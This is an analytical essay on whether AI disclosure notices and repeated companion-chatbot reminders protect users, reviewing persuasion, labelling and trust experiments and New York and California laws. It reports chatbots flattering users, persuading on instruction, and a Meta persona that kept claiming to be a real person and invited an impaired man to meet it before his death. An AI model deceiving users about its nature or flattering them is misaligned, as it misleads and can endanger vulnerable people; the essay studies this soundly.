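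DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had ChatGPT correct 2,144 Americans' misconceptions about economics, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some had first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources aligned with the opposing party, next to a picture of OpenAI's chief executive with one of that party's leading politicians. This warning both reduced the correction by 28% and slightly lowered trust in AI (*d* = 0.10). People who saw it also wrote and argued more.

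*Sensed but Not Told* (2026) adds a weaker example. Participants rated a chatbot as less persuasive after learning that it had been adapting to their bodily signals, but there was no comparable change in how much their attitudes shifted. They always learned this halfway through the session, so fatigue or familiarity could explain the lower ratings.

These results make trust scores a poor guide to whether a notice protects anyone. The flattery warning lowered trust but had no reliable effect on influence, while the persuasion warning roughly halved the change in political views. A legislature that saw only the trust scores would have preferred the flattery warning. The tests of the two warnings also differed in topic, chatbot and the kind of trust measured, so they don't show that trust never matters.

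### Why an identity notice does so little

The simplest explanation is that people already knew they were talking to an AI. This fits the British experiment almost perfectly, since 98% of the people without a label knew. It cannot explain the results of Gallegos and colleagues, whose readers mostly did not know, or those of Boissin and colleagues and Chen and colleagues, who misled some participants about who or what they were talking to. To explain all the results, identity would have to matter whenever people are mistaken about it, but so far it has mattered in only some of those experiments.

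Boissin and colleagues favor the explanation that good arguments persuade people whatever their source. The argument that a supposed secret plot would have required thousands of people to keep quiet is equally good whether a chatbot or a historian makes it. Chatbots in these experiments offered plenty of such material. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr counted about two checkable claims per message and seven in a typical conversation.

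But the arguments alone can't explain why the intent notice halved the effect of the same instructions on the same model, or why the warning about political bias made a difference. A better explanation is that people also use information about a source when it helps them judge how far to believe the arguments. Suppose a chatbot cites three studies in favour of free bus travel. These are much weaker evidence if it was instructed to argue for free buses than if it was looking for whatever evidence exists, because with those instructions it would have found three favourable studies anyway. A user who reads "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion" therefore has reason to discount the studies. "You are talking to an AI" gives her little reason to do so, because she can't tell from it whether the chatbot has such instructions.

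On this account, people in the experiments behaved fairly sensibly, because they ignored a fact that had little bearing on the evidence and reacted to one that was relevant to it. The account also explains why labels work on images, where AI authorship undermines what the picture seems to prove. It fits the health experiment less well, since people there discounted the same kind of argument because a machine made it. They may have assumed that the machine was set up to defend the vaccine, which would fit their view of it as less neutral.

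Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a notice may change what people think of a chatbot without reducing its influence, because flattery may work by making people feel understood. None of their banners reduced how understood, validated and cared for people felt. A woman who has just read that the chatbot agrees with everyone may still end the conversation more certain that her sister started the argument. The researchers cite earlier work in which flattery still affected people who recognised that it was insincere.

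They offer two other explanations. People may accept that flattery misleads users in general but assume they are the exception. Or the warning may make people feel that they now understand the system, and so make them more comfortable relying on it.

The bypass explanation would account for why the flattery warning barely helped while the intent notice helped a great deal. The wording could also explain the difference, since "May agree with you even when you are wrong" describes only a possibility, while the intent notice told people exactly what this chatbot was about to do. Adding a banner telling users that this chatbot had orders to take their side, and a group that talked to an honest chatbot, would help separate these explanations. If people still became surer that they were right after reading such a banner, bypassing would look much more likely.

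An identity notice tells users nothing new if they already know they are talking to an AI, and that is enough to explain why it fails for them. The other explanations become important when a legislature has to decide what else to put in the notice.

### What a single short chat leaves open

Most of these participants came from online panels such as Prolific, whose members answer surveys for pay. They are used to reading instructions and, as Gallegos and colleagues note, relatively familiar with AI-generated text. Before assigning anyone to a group, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also screened out 109 people who wrote incoherent answers or failed both attention checks. These are reasonable ways to get clean data, but they leave out some of the people a notice is meant to help, including children and adults who rarely go online.

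One finding hints that older people might react differently to an AI label. In the study by Gallegos and colleagues, older readers' views moved about three points less when the label named an AI than when it named a human. The researchers examined five characteristics, including age, so this finding needs to be replicated before anyone bases a law on it.

The experiments also gave people reasons to stay in the conversation. Participants in the British study were earning money and had to complete two rounds before they could continue. Of the 1,025 people who reached one of the cards, only five left while it was on the screen. An ordinary voter who learns she is talking to a campaign's bot can close the window, and customers who heard the disclosure on the 2019 sales calls ended them much sooner. A notice could therefore protect people by prompting them to leave, even if it does nothing for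 those who stay. Whether leaving benefits them depends on what they would have heard.

Conditions were otherwise close to ideal for the notice, since people could not skip the card and had little time to get used to the banner. The failure of the identity notice is therefore more convincing, because a small line of text in a real app is unlikely to do better. The intent notice succeeded under the same favorable conditions, but this result is less certain because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect that the effect may fade as people see the notice repeatedly.

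The studies mostly measured opinions and intentions. Ibrahim and colleagues asked whether people ought to apologise, not whether they did. None of the conversations lasted long enough for anyone to become attached to the chatbot or to learn from experience how good its advice was. A user with that experience might give a notice less weight because she has better evidence of her own, or she might have learned what "AI" implies and respond to the notice more sensibly.

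In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied how such a history begins. People discussed five reasoning questions with the same AI adviser, which argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they learned quickly, following a reliable adviser 67% of the time and an unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, an adviser that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and one that was always right persuaded them 38% of the time.

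Outside the laboratory, people often never find out whether advice was right. Someone who asks a chatbot about a tax rule or a quarrel with a friend may use it for years without being shown the correct answer. Defenders of identity notices assume that users already have sound beliefs about AI that a notice can bring to mind. The results of Jones and colleagues suggest that regular chatbot use won't necessarily produce those beliefs.

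## When an AI label lowers trust, and whether the lower trust is more accurate

Many experiments find that people think less of a text or a person once they learn that AI was involved. These results differ from the finding that identity notices change almost nothing in a live chat, mostly because the experiments compared and measured different things. Since a label clearly can lower trust, we also need to know whether people who trust less judge better, as the fourth premise of the argument for notices requires.

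### People who admit to using AI

*The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments on people and organisations that use AI in their work, including supervisors, professors, analysts, artists and investment funds. Participants consistently placed less trust in those who disclosed their AI use than in those who did not. More than 5,000 people took part, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*.

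Disclosing AI use lowered trust whether the disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, and with several different wordings. The drop was smaller, but still present, among people who like technology and think AI is accurate. Trust fell further when a third party exposed the AI use than when it was disclosed.

Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to legitimacy, which is roughly whether people think someone is doing the job properly. A student who learns that her professor marked her essay with AI may feel that he skipped work he was paid to do, even if the mark is fair. The reason for using AI can also matter. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes research in which people responded better to AI-generated news images when the newsroom said it wanted to protect someone's privacy than when it said it wanted to save money.

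The 13 experiments measured trust in whoever used the AI, so they apply more directly to a company that delegates work to a chatbot than to the chatbot itself. A bank that replaces its advisers with a chatbot may well lose trust for the same reason the professor does. But the experiments do not show that people would believe a chatbot's answers less after being told it is an AI.

Mentioning AI also lowers trust in doctors. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated a doctor's trustworthiness at 3.88 on average when AI wasn't mentioned. The rating was 3.62 if the doctor used AI for diagnosis, 3.61 if for treatment and 3.66 if only for administration. People were also less willing to make an appointment in all three cases, and the differences between the three uses were not significant. Using AI for administrative tasks such as invoicing has little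 bearing on whether a diagnosis is right, so participants seem to have reacted more to the mention of AI than to what the AI did.

### Comfort and medical advice

In *AI can help people feel heard* (2024), Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak asked participants to describe a complex situation they were facing. Each participant received a reply written by a person or an AI and labelled, accurately or not, as human or AI. The AI's replies made people feel more heard than the human replies did, but the AI label made them feel less heard. These effects roughly cancelled out, and *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* reports that people felt equally heard by humans and by AI when the labels were accurate.

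In a 2025 replication by Rubin and colleagues, an AI wrote every reply and only the label varied. People again found the replies more empathetic when they thought a human had written them. They found replies labeled as human less empathetic if they suspected the writer had used AI to edit them.

The label doesn't always cancel the AI's advantage. People judging replies to someone else still found the AI's replies more compassionate, even when they knew which replies were the AI's. An onlooker may care less than the recipient about whether a person wrote the reply.

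In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants repeatedly chose between a human reply and an AI reply, both truthfully labeled. They chose humans more often, but rated the AI replies higher when they chose them. The people who chose AI may have been those who already liked it, so the ratings don't show that everyone would have been happier with it. But the experiments suggest that a label can affect where people go for comfort more than what they think of the comfort they get.

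It is hard to say whether a lower empathy rating is more accurate. If a good reply is one that shows an understanding of the situation and responds sensibly, the AI label led people to underrate replies with the same wording. But someone who has just lost her father may want to know that another person thought about her. She learns from the AI label that nobody did, so she has reason to value the reply less.

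Medical advice is a clearer case, because its reliability does not depend on whether the adviser cares. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) showed 2,280 people the same four exchanges between a patient and an online health service. They told some participants that the answers came from a doctor, others that they came from an AI chatbot, and the rest that they came from a doctor and an AI working together. Both AI labels made the answers seem less reliable and less empathetic than the doctor label did (*d* of roughly 0.2 to 0.3), though no harder to understand. In the second of two experiments, participants were also less willing to follow advice with an AI label (*d* of at least 0.31).

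ChatGPT had drafted every answer and a doctor had edited and checked it, so only the label naming both was accurate. People trusted answers with that label no more than answers labeled as AI alone.

Reis and colleagues also let participants in the second experiment save a link to the service. About 19.3% did so when they thought doctors ran it and 18.5% when they thought a chatbot did. With 410 people in each group, a true difference of five percentage points in either direction is possible. Participants may also have saved the link only out of curiosity, so this result doesn't negate the lower willingness to follow the advice.

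Other cues can matter as much as the label. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, told 1,502 Americans that health advice came from a human nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. People found the human nurse's advice most credible, but in some comparisons, whether the advice matched common sense mattered at least as much as its source. Participants were sceptical of accurate but surprising advice, such as treating chest discomfort as acid reflux when the circumstances made a heart attack unlikely. Compared with other participants, people who distrusted conventional medicine rated the AI nurse as more competent and the human nurse as less competent, so an AI label may raise trust for some of them.

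How highly people rate advice can also affect who they think wrote it. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, mental health clinicians guessed no better than chance whether an expert or an AI had written psychological advice, but they rated advice more highly when they believed an expert had written it. They may have guessed "expert" because they liked what they read. Reis and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning the labels at random.

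### What the meta-analyses add

*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 effects from experiments with 76,142 people. On average, people responded slightly less favourably to AI than to humans (*d* = −0.21). Results varied so much that the average is a poor guide to any particular product. The 95% prediction interval, which estimates where the true effect in a new experiment would fall, runs from −1.20 to 0.78, a range that includes both a strong dislike of AI and a strong preference for it.

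Much of the aversion comes from older research:

| Period | Number of effects | Average *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2010 | 14 | −0.33 |
| 2010 to 2014 | 29 | −0.47 |
| 2015 to 2019 | 97 | −0.42 |
| 2020 onwards | 300 | −0.12 |

In the most recent period, people judged AI to be about as competent as humans (*d* = 0.02), but still felt less positive about it (−0.17) and were less inclined to use it or act on its advice (−0.19). The analysis includes nothing published after 2023, so most of these participants had little or no experience of current chatbots. The aversion may have continued to shrink since then, but the analysis doesn't cover those years.

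Zehnle and colleagues also conclude that effects are smaller in more realistic experiments, but the separate comparisons give this only mixed support. Effects were somewhat smaller when researchers measured actual behaviour (−0.14 against −0.23), but no smaller in field settings (−0.25 against −0.21). Only 21 effects came from field settings.

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a second meta-analysis, published in Psychological Bulletin, covers 442 effects from 163 studies with 82,078 people. Its hypothesis is that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans at a task and that the task needs no personal touch. The average effect favoured AI when both conditions were met (*d* = 0.27) and humans otherwise (*d* = −0.50).

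By this account, the same AI label could raise trust in a program that checks arithmetic and lower trust in one that comforts grieving people. These changes would make trust more accurate only if people were right about which tasks AI does well.

The two analyses contradict each other on robots. Zehnle and colleagues found the strongest aversion to robots (−0.83, from only 13 effects), while *AI aversion or appreciation?* reports that the preference for AI was stronger for robots than for algorithms. This contradiction is a reason for caution about the subgroup results in both.

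### Compared with a human, or with no notice?

Most of these experiments compare an AI label with a human one. A disclosure law instead adds an AI label where there was no label, which can have a much smaller effect.

Suppose people rate the same advice 5.3 if a doctor's name is on it, 5.0 if it has no author and 4.9 if the label names an AI. An experiment comparing only the doctor and AI labels would show a gap of 0.4 points. Relative to the unlabelled advice, the AI label lowers the rating by only 0.1, while the doctor's name raises it by 0.3.

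There is good evidence that this extra credit exists. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes research in which people thought better of human-made advertisements when told who had made them, which the researchers called "human favoritism". In the meta-analysis by Zehnle and colleagues, people responded worse to AI than to human experts (*d* = −0.27), but no worse than to human non-experts (*d* = 0.01). Much of the penalty for AI therefore seems to reflect respect for doctors, financial planners and other professionals.

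Where the unlabelled rating falls depends on whom people assume they are dealing with. If a notice works only by correcting that assumption, we can estimate its average effect:

effect of the notice ≈ share of people who would otherwise assume a human × gap between the human and AI labels

In the British campaign experiment, 98% of people without a label already knew they were talking to a chatbot. Even if the other 2% all thought it was human, a gap of 0.21 would produce an average effect of only about 0.004, far too small for any realistic experiment to detect. If half the users had assumed they were talking to a human, the effect would be about 0.1. On a sales call where nearly everyone assumes the caller is human, a notice would produce almost the full gap. That gap may be much larger than 0.21 when the caller is already unwelcome.

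Two German experiments illustrate the difference, using similar measures and the same information about nanoparticles in sunscreen. In the first, all 508 participants knew that the information came from a chatbot, and a disclaimer about the chatbot's unknown data sources did not significantly change how trustworthy they found it. In the second, with 1,059 participants, those who thought the information came from a professor trusted the source about half a standard deviation more than those who thought it came from a chatbot.

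*How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha, 2026) compared true labels, false labels and no labels. Its 285 participants rated the same financial advice, written in the style of an AI, a certified planner and an online forum, on ten qualities. Compared with no labels, true labels significantly changed only one of the ten ratings, raising the one for how well the advice suited the person's situation. Falsely crediting the AI-style advice to a planner or a forum raised its rating for overall quality by *d* = 0.42.

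This suggests that stopping a bot from posing as a financial planner matters more than labelling a bot that nobody mistakes for one. The evidence is modest. Each group had about 95 people, who read short scenarios instead of making decisions about their own money. Participants could also tell something about the source from the writing, since they preferred the planner's style to the AI's on eight of the ten qualities even without labels.

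The estimate above can't explain every null result. In several of the persuasion experiments, people wrongly believed they were hearing from a human and still changed their minds by about the same amount. Those experiments measured influence, which can stay the same even if trust falls.

In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) showed 3,861 British adults, drawn at random from the postal address list, an article about a universal basic income in the style of the BBC's website. Half the articles ended with a statement that ChatGPT had generated them. The statement lowered readers' ratings of the article's accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale, but changed support for the policy by only 0.02, which could easily be chance.

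Some participants read a short, neutral explanation of what generative AI is and how news sites use it before they saw the article. The label lowered perceived accuracy by about 0.08 points among these participants and about 0.24 points among the rest. Wang and colleagues collected their data in mid-2024, when about half the public had heard little or nothing about generative AI. Part of the drop may therefore have been a reaction to something unfamiliar, and the drop may be smaller today.

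### Do people judge better with a label?

Trusting the same text less when it is labeled as AI can be reasonable rather than prejudiced. A patient who can't assess medical advice has to go by its source. If chatbots made more mistakes than doctors, she would be sensible to trust a chatbot's answer less, even when that answer happened to be right. Experiments with identical text show that people use the label, but not whether using it helps them.

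In Zehnle and colleagues' data, the average response was −0.53 where the AI performed worse than the human, −0.23 where the two performed equally well, and −0.11 where the AI performed better. The last figure is not reliably different from zero. People seem to take performance into account, but they still respond less favorably to an AI than to a human who performs equally well.

In spring 2024, 433 people in China rated eight health posts for an experiment published in the Journal of Science Communication in 2026. GPT-4 wrote all eight in the style of the social network Weibo. Four were accurate, and four repeated rumours that a national fact-checking service had debunked. Some posts, chosen at random, carried a red notice that AI had generated them.

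The notice made accurate posts seem less credible, by about 0.21 points on a five-point scale, and made false posts seem more credible. People became worse at telling the two apart. The researchers had predicted the opposite, which is also what a legislator would want.

The researchers suggest that readers associate machines with objectivity, which makes a false claim that sounds factual more believable, and that they find a correct explanation less convincing without a human expert's judgement. A simpler possible explanation is that the notice made readers less sure of their own judgement. That would pull both ratings towards the middle of the scale, because the researchers had selected accurate posts that people in a pre-test found convincing and false ones that they mostly doubted. The study used only four false posts, and its participants may view AI more favourably than people elsewhere,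 so the increase in belief needs replication before anyone relies on it.

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, ran a larger test with pictures. They showed 1,354 people in the EU and the United States 24 social media posts, half with AI-generated images and half with human-made ones. Within each half, six posts made true claims and six made false ones. One group saw no labels, while two groups saw "AI-Generated" labels, some of which were deliberately wrong in one of those groups. The table compares the two groups that saw labels with the one that did not:

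| Post | What happened to belief | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| False claim, AI-generated image | Fell | Better |
| True claim, AI-generated image | Fell | Worse |
| False claim, human-made image | Rose | Worse |
| True claim, human-made image | No detectable change | Unchanged |

Participants apparently took the label as a sign that a claim was false and its absence as a sign that a claim was true. Höltervennhoff and colleagues calculated the overall effect on sensitivity, or *d′*, which measures how well people distinguish true claims from false ones, regardless of how willing they are to believe things in general, and is zero for someone who can't tell them apart. Sensitivity fell from 0.47 without labels to 0.41 with them. For a person with no leaning towards belief or disbelief, that is a drop from about 59% correct answers to 58%.

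The decline is tiny and barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.046). It is stronger evidence against a large improvement than for real harm. About three quarters of the participants who had seen the labels wanted them on real platforms.

The result also depends on how many of the AI-generated images accompanied true claims. In the study, half did, and the researchers wrote many of those captions themselves because they could not find enough suitable examples. If nine out of ten AI-generated images on a real platform accompanied false claims, people who took the label as a sign that a claim was false would be right much more often. Similarly, general distrust of a chatbot makes people's judgments more accurate only where most of its advice is bad.

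Sometimes people are right to trust all of an AI's advice less. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment with 876 people in which showing them AI advice lowered the share of correct answers by about 20 percentage points, or 13 when the stakes were higher. The advice also made people less willing to suspend judgement. A notice that led these participants to ignore the advice would have helped them.

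In the Chinese experiment and the one with pictures, the label had opposite effects on belief in false material, raising it in one and lowering it in the other. In both, the label made people doubt accurate material and didn't make them better overall at distinguishing true from false. Both experiments tested labels on fixed posts, which provide only indirect evidence about conversations, so the results count against the fourth premise but don't settle it.

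### Credit for what carries no label

When only some items carry a warning, people tend to believe the items without one more. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), which reviews this research, calls this the implied truth effect and notes that it persists even when researchers explain how they assigned the warnings. The extra belief in false claims with human-made images looks like an example. But Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with AI labels on headlines that did not find this effect, so the effect may depend on the material.

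The same review describes an experiment in which people read Airbnb host profiles, all written by humans. Telling readers that AI had written a profile lowered their trust only if they believed they were seeing both human and AI profiles. When readers think every item comes from the same kind of author, a label doesn't help them choose between items.

For chatbots, this suggests that a notice will matter most on dating sites, helplines and other services where users might meet either a person or a machine. On these services, once people expect every AI to announce itself, an account that doesn't will look more human than it would have before the law. The law may therefore reduce trust in legitimate companies that comply and increase trust in scammers who ignore it. This effect is plausible, but no experiment discussed here tested it in conversation.

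Höltervennhoff and colleagues also suggest certifying authentic content. YouTube, for example, marks some videos as "Captured with a camera" when data attached to the file confirms it. A dating site could similarly verify that a real person owns an account. That would catch a fully automated scammer, but not a person who passes the check and then pastes in ChatGPT's replies.

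## Repeated reminders to users of companion chatbots

The labels in those experiments mostly appeared once, on a text or a person that participants had never encountered. Someone with a companion chatbot may have talked to it every evening for a year. Several laws require operators to keep reminding even long-term users that the chatbot is an AI, and two researchers argue that these reminders could leave some users worse off.

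### Every three hours

Users of every age must receive New York's notice at the start of an interaction and every three hours after that. The text published by the New York State Senate allows the notice to be spoken or written, as long as it is "clear and conspicuous". An earlier bill on the Senate's website required bold capitals of at least 16 points and a sentence saying that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion". The enacted law dropped that sentence, although it is still listed as a requirement in an interview by Higley (2026) in *Ask the expert*. The omission matters because some companion users would dispute a claim about what the chatbot can feel, even though most would accept that they aren't talking to a human.

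California requires repeated reminders only for minors. Under the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), an operator that knows a user is a minor must tell the user that they are talking to an AI. By default, it must then remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is "artificially generated and not human".

If the three hours must be continuous conversation, both rules miss a lot of heavy use. A New Yorker who talks to her companion chatbot for an hour every evening sees the opening notice each time but never the three-hour reminder. A Californian teenager with the same habit never gets the prompt to take a break.

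The European Commission expects AI companions to give periodic reminders but does not say how often. It also asks for "context-aware disclosures", which a provider could time by watching for signs that a user has become confused about what she is talking to. Such confusion has little to do with how long she has been online.

### Losing sight of a known fact

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, explained the theory behind the reminders to BTPM in *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025). He said that people know the companion is an AI, but "you start to treat it like it is a human", and that the reminder interrupts a growing emotional attachment. The governor's announcement of the law, which Flack Broadcasting published as *Governor Hochul announces safeguards for AI companions operating in New York State*, lists the reminders under the heading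 "Interrupt extended use".

A reminder might work by bringing to mind that the chatbot is an AI, or simply by making the user stop typing for a moment. If the effect comes from the pause, a message that says "Time for a break?" would work just as well without mentioning AI.

Interviews with companion users give the theory some support. A participant in *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations* (2026) felt that the chatbot became more human as they used it, and several people told their companions more than they had intended. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), a woman who had confided her fear of still being single at college said that her companion went from being like a tool to like a person "in my eyes". But the phrases "more human" and "in my eyes" show that both users still knew they were talking to an AI. That knowledge seems to have stopped affecting how they felt, and a reminder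 would have to make it affect them again.

### The case that reminders may harm

Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, made the case against mandatory reminders in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* sets out their reasoning. Theirs is an opinion paper, and its steps do not all have the same support:

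| Step | What supports it | Kind of support |
|---|---|---|
| People who seek out a companion chatbot know it is not human | Users' own accounts | Direct |
| They become attached to it anyway | Users' own accounts | Direct |
| Some confide in it because it is not human, and confiding creates closeness | Separate studies of each half | Direct for each half |
| So a reminder may strengthen attachment | No test | Inference |
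| Some users are sad that their companion is not human | Users' own accounts | Direct |
| So a reminder may deepen distress or isolation | No test | Inference |
| In extreme cases, it may prompt suicidal thoughts | A few deaths | Speculative inference |

The first two steps are well supported for adults who chose a companion app. In *Should chatbots remind you that they're not real*, Laestadius told Kokal (2026) that she and Campos-Castillo found people forming long friendships and romances with Replika, which openly advertises itself as AI. She added that someone can know a chatbot isn't human and still feel that it is "a bit sentient". These accounts don't rule out that knowing Replika is AI affects attachment, though, because nobody compared these users with equally lonely people who believed it was human. Those people might have become even more attached.

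Some children may not know that they are talking to software. Kitson (2026), in *Chatbots blurring lines between humans and software, researchers warn*, reports that the MIT psychologist Sherry Turkle cites interviews with parents whose children are convinced that there is a person inside the phone. This evidence is second-hand, but it is a reason not to assume that what is true of adult Replika users is also true of children.

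The claim that reminders strengthen attachment is hard to reconcile with the first step, that users already know they are confiding in a machine. If they already know, a reminder gives them no new reason to confide. It could make them confide more only by bringing the fact to mind, and Bores relies on the same mechanism to make them less attached. If a reminder can affect people who already know, we need evidence about whether it makes them more or less attached.

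The limited evidence leans against the claim. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) report two randomised studies in which 492 people completed a text version of a procedure designed to make strangers feel close quickly, with replies from either a person or a language model. In deep conversations, the AI created more closeness than people did, but only when participants thought it was human. PsyPost's *Deceptive AI interactions can feel more deep and genuine* reports that, among 334 participants analysed, those who believed they were talking to an AI felt less close to their partner and wrote shorter replies, whoever the partner really was. Guy Laban, who worked on the experiment with the supposed research assistant Sam, told Dolan that people in his earlier studies had usually disclosed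 more to a human than to a robot or chatbot at a first meeting.

Dubé (2026), in *10 Questions to Fall in Love with A Chatbot*, found no significant difference when 307 people rated a potential partner's dating profile under a human or an AI label. Reading a profile is very different from having a conversation, so this result only weakly contradicts Kleinert and colleagues. Both experiments used strangers and a single label, so they don't show how repeated reminders affect someone who talks to the same companion every day.

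The claim about distress is more plausible. One user in *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) described turning to a bot when feeling low, remembering that it was "entirely fictitious" and ending up lonelier. A participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) felt "really sad that I'm venting to an AI" because there seemed to be no one else. Taenyun Kim, a doctoral student who uses chatbots, told The State News that a reminder would make him "really feel miserable" (*AI companion chatbots regulations are being reevaluated as they expand*, 2026). The first two people had the upsetting thought without being shown a notice, and Kim was predicting his own reaction. A notice could plausibly have the same effect, but nobody has tested this.

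How the reminder appears may matter a good deal. Laestadius told Kokal that Replika users were most distressed when the chatbot behaved erratically and broke the illusion, and that some described feeling suicidal. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports that some users grieve when an update changes a companion's personality. A banner at the edge of the screen doesn't change the character, but *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of risks and remedies, proposes that chatbots periodically break character to remind users what they are. To someone in the middle of a confession, that could feel like a friend turning cold. If reminders harm anyone, those in the companion's own voice seem most likely to.

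The last step is the fear that a vulnerable person, told that the companion does not exist in this reality, might try to leave this reality to join it. Campos-Castillo points to a young person whose final message expressed such a wish. She also told Higley about two teenagers who died after regularly talking to chatbots, and whose notebooks repeated a phrase from an online community about "shifting" to other realities. She acknowledges that outside stress and mental health struggles may have led to both the chatbot use and the wish to shift. Nothing in these accounts indicates that a reminder triggered these events, so they are not evidence that reminders cause deaths. The possibility is still serious enough to affect how researchers run a trial.

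Laestadius thinks the law should forbid chatbots from lying about what they are. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo accept that reminders may be useful in some contexts, and they want research on when operators should send them.

### What supporters can answer

The American Psychological Association, by contrast, encourages developers to build in regular reminders in its health advisory on AI. Supporters of reminders can fairly say that sadness isn't always harmful. A woman upset to realise she has nobody else to talk to may ring her sister the next day, or go back to the app for comfort. A survey taken five minutes after the reminder would record the same distress in both cases.

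They can also point out that the status quo has its own risks. Harvard's D^3 institute describes a study in which Replika users rated themselves closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member. It also reports that Julian De Freitas, who studies AI companions at Harvard, sees all the behavioural signs of attachment in such users, including distress at separation. Psychologists disagree about this. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies, which concluded that people form meaningful bonds with chatbots and robots but that the evidence falls short of true attachment or addiction. If that is right, the problem that reminders are meant to solve is less certain than legislators think.

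Campos-Castillo's best reply, which she gave to The State News, is that any additional harm from reminders would affect some users more than others, because people often turn to chatbots when they lack company or medical care. A reminder could therefore help most users slightly, or not at all, while hurting the loneliest.

### Getting used to it

Users who develop the "banner blindness" that worries the Commission no longer notice the reminder, so it neither protects nor distresses them. The harm that Laestadius and Campos-Castillo fear is therefore most likely in the first weeks, or when a reminder arrives at a bad moment. Varying the wording or timing would keep people noticing the reminder, but it would also prolong any distress the message causes.

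No published trial appears to have compared companion chatbot users who get repeated reminders that they are talking to an AI with similar users who don't. The closest study is *Safety Nudges* (2026), which tested a browser extension that uses a second model to check replies from ChatGPT and Claude and warns users about risky ones. These warnings concern particular replies and give users no new information about whether they are talking to an AI. Every participant also had the week without warnings first, so any change in the second week might have come from different tasks or from knowing that researchers were studying chatbot risks.

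Designers have tried much shorter intervals than three hours. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) lists a dialog that interrupts an app after 20 minutes and asks whether the user wants to leave or continue. Habituation can also be measured simply. *LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior* (2026) recorded the first weekly message each person left unanswered for 48 hours, and so could plot how many people were still responding after each round.

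### Two deaths

Thongbue Wongbandue was a retired man in New Jersey with cognitive impairments. Reuters' *Love, lies, and AI* (2025) reported that a Meta chatbot called "Big sis Billie" repeatedly assured him in romantic Facebook Messenger chats that she was real, invited him to her apartment and gave an address. He fell while hurrying in the dark to catch a train to meet her, injured his head and neck, and died after three days on life support. The chat carried a small "AI" label, according to Particle.news' *Meta Revises AI Chatbot Guidelines Following Fatal Lure of Elderly User*. Meta's spokesman said that examples Reuters had exposed from the company's internal guidelines were "erroneous and inconsistent" with its policy, and that the company had removed them.

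The case shows that a label can be on the screen and still fail, but not whether Wongbandue noticed it, understood it or believed the chatbot instead. A man with cognitive impairments may forget that he is talking to an AI even if he once knew it, so the rationale for reminders applies to him more than to most users. But he would have had to weigh any reminder against a chatbot that kept claiming to be human. *Meta's human-like chatbot personas can mislead users and result in real-world harm*, an article in The Decoder, quotes his daughter's objection to the chatbot's invitation: "for a bot to say 'Come visit me' is insane."

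The second case is a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide after long exchanges with a chatbot on Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters. His family sued in October 2024. CIPPIC's *Digital Companions, Real Consequences* (2025) notes that Character.AI and OpenAI have since faced several suits over deaths. The chats on Character.AI carried a disclaimer, but *An Examination of Generative AI Response to Suicide Inquires* says that the messages may have led the boy to withdraw from his family and believe the chatbot was real.

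"Real" could mean several things here. He may have thought that a human was typing, that the character was conscious, or that she existed somewhere he could reach. A disclaimer addresses the first belief but perhaps neither of the others. The lawsuit's allegations do not settle whether he needed a stronger reminder, as someone who favours reminders could conclude, or whether he already knew and knowing made no difference, as a critic could conclude.

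We also can't use cases like these to estimate how often notices fail. If a notice prevented nine out of ten such misunderstandings, only the tenth would end up in a newspaper or a court.

### A trial that could settle most of it

The participants should be adults who already use a companion chatbot, since a new user has had no time to lose sight of anything. Everyone would get an honest notice at the start, and the chatbot would answer truthfully whenever someone asked what it was. The groups would differ in what appeared after every 30 minutes of conversation, counted across sessions:

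| Group | Message | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| A | None | Baseline |
| B | "Tap to continue" | The interruption (against A) |
| C | "You are talking to an AI, not a human. Tap to continue" | The fact (against B) |
| D | The same, with a suggestion to take a break | The suggestion (against C) |
| E | C's message, sent only when the user seems confused about what the chatbot is | The timing (against C) |

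Operators could run groups A and B with adults in California, where the law doesn't require reminders for adults, but not in New York, where it does.

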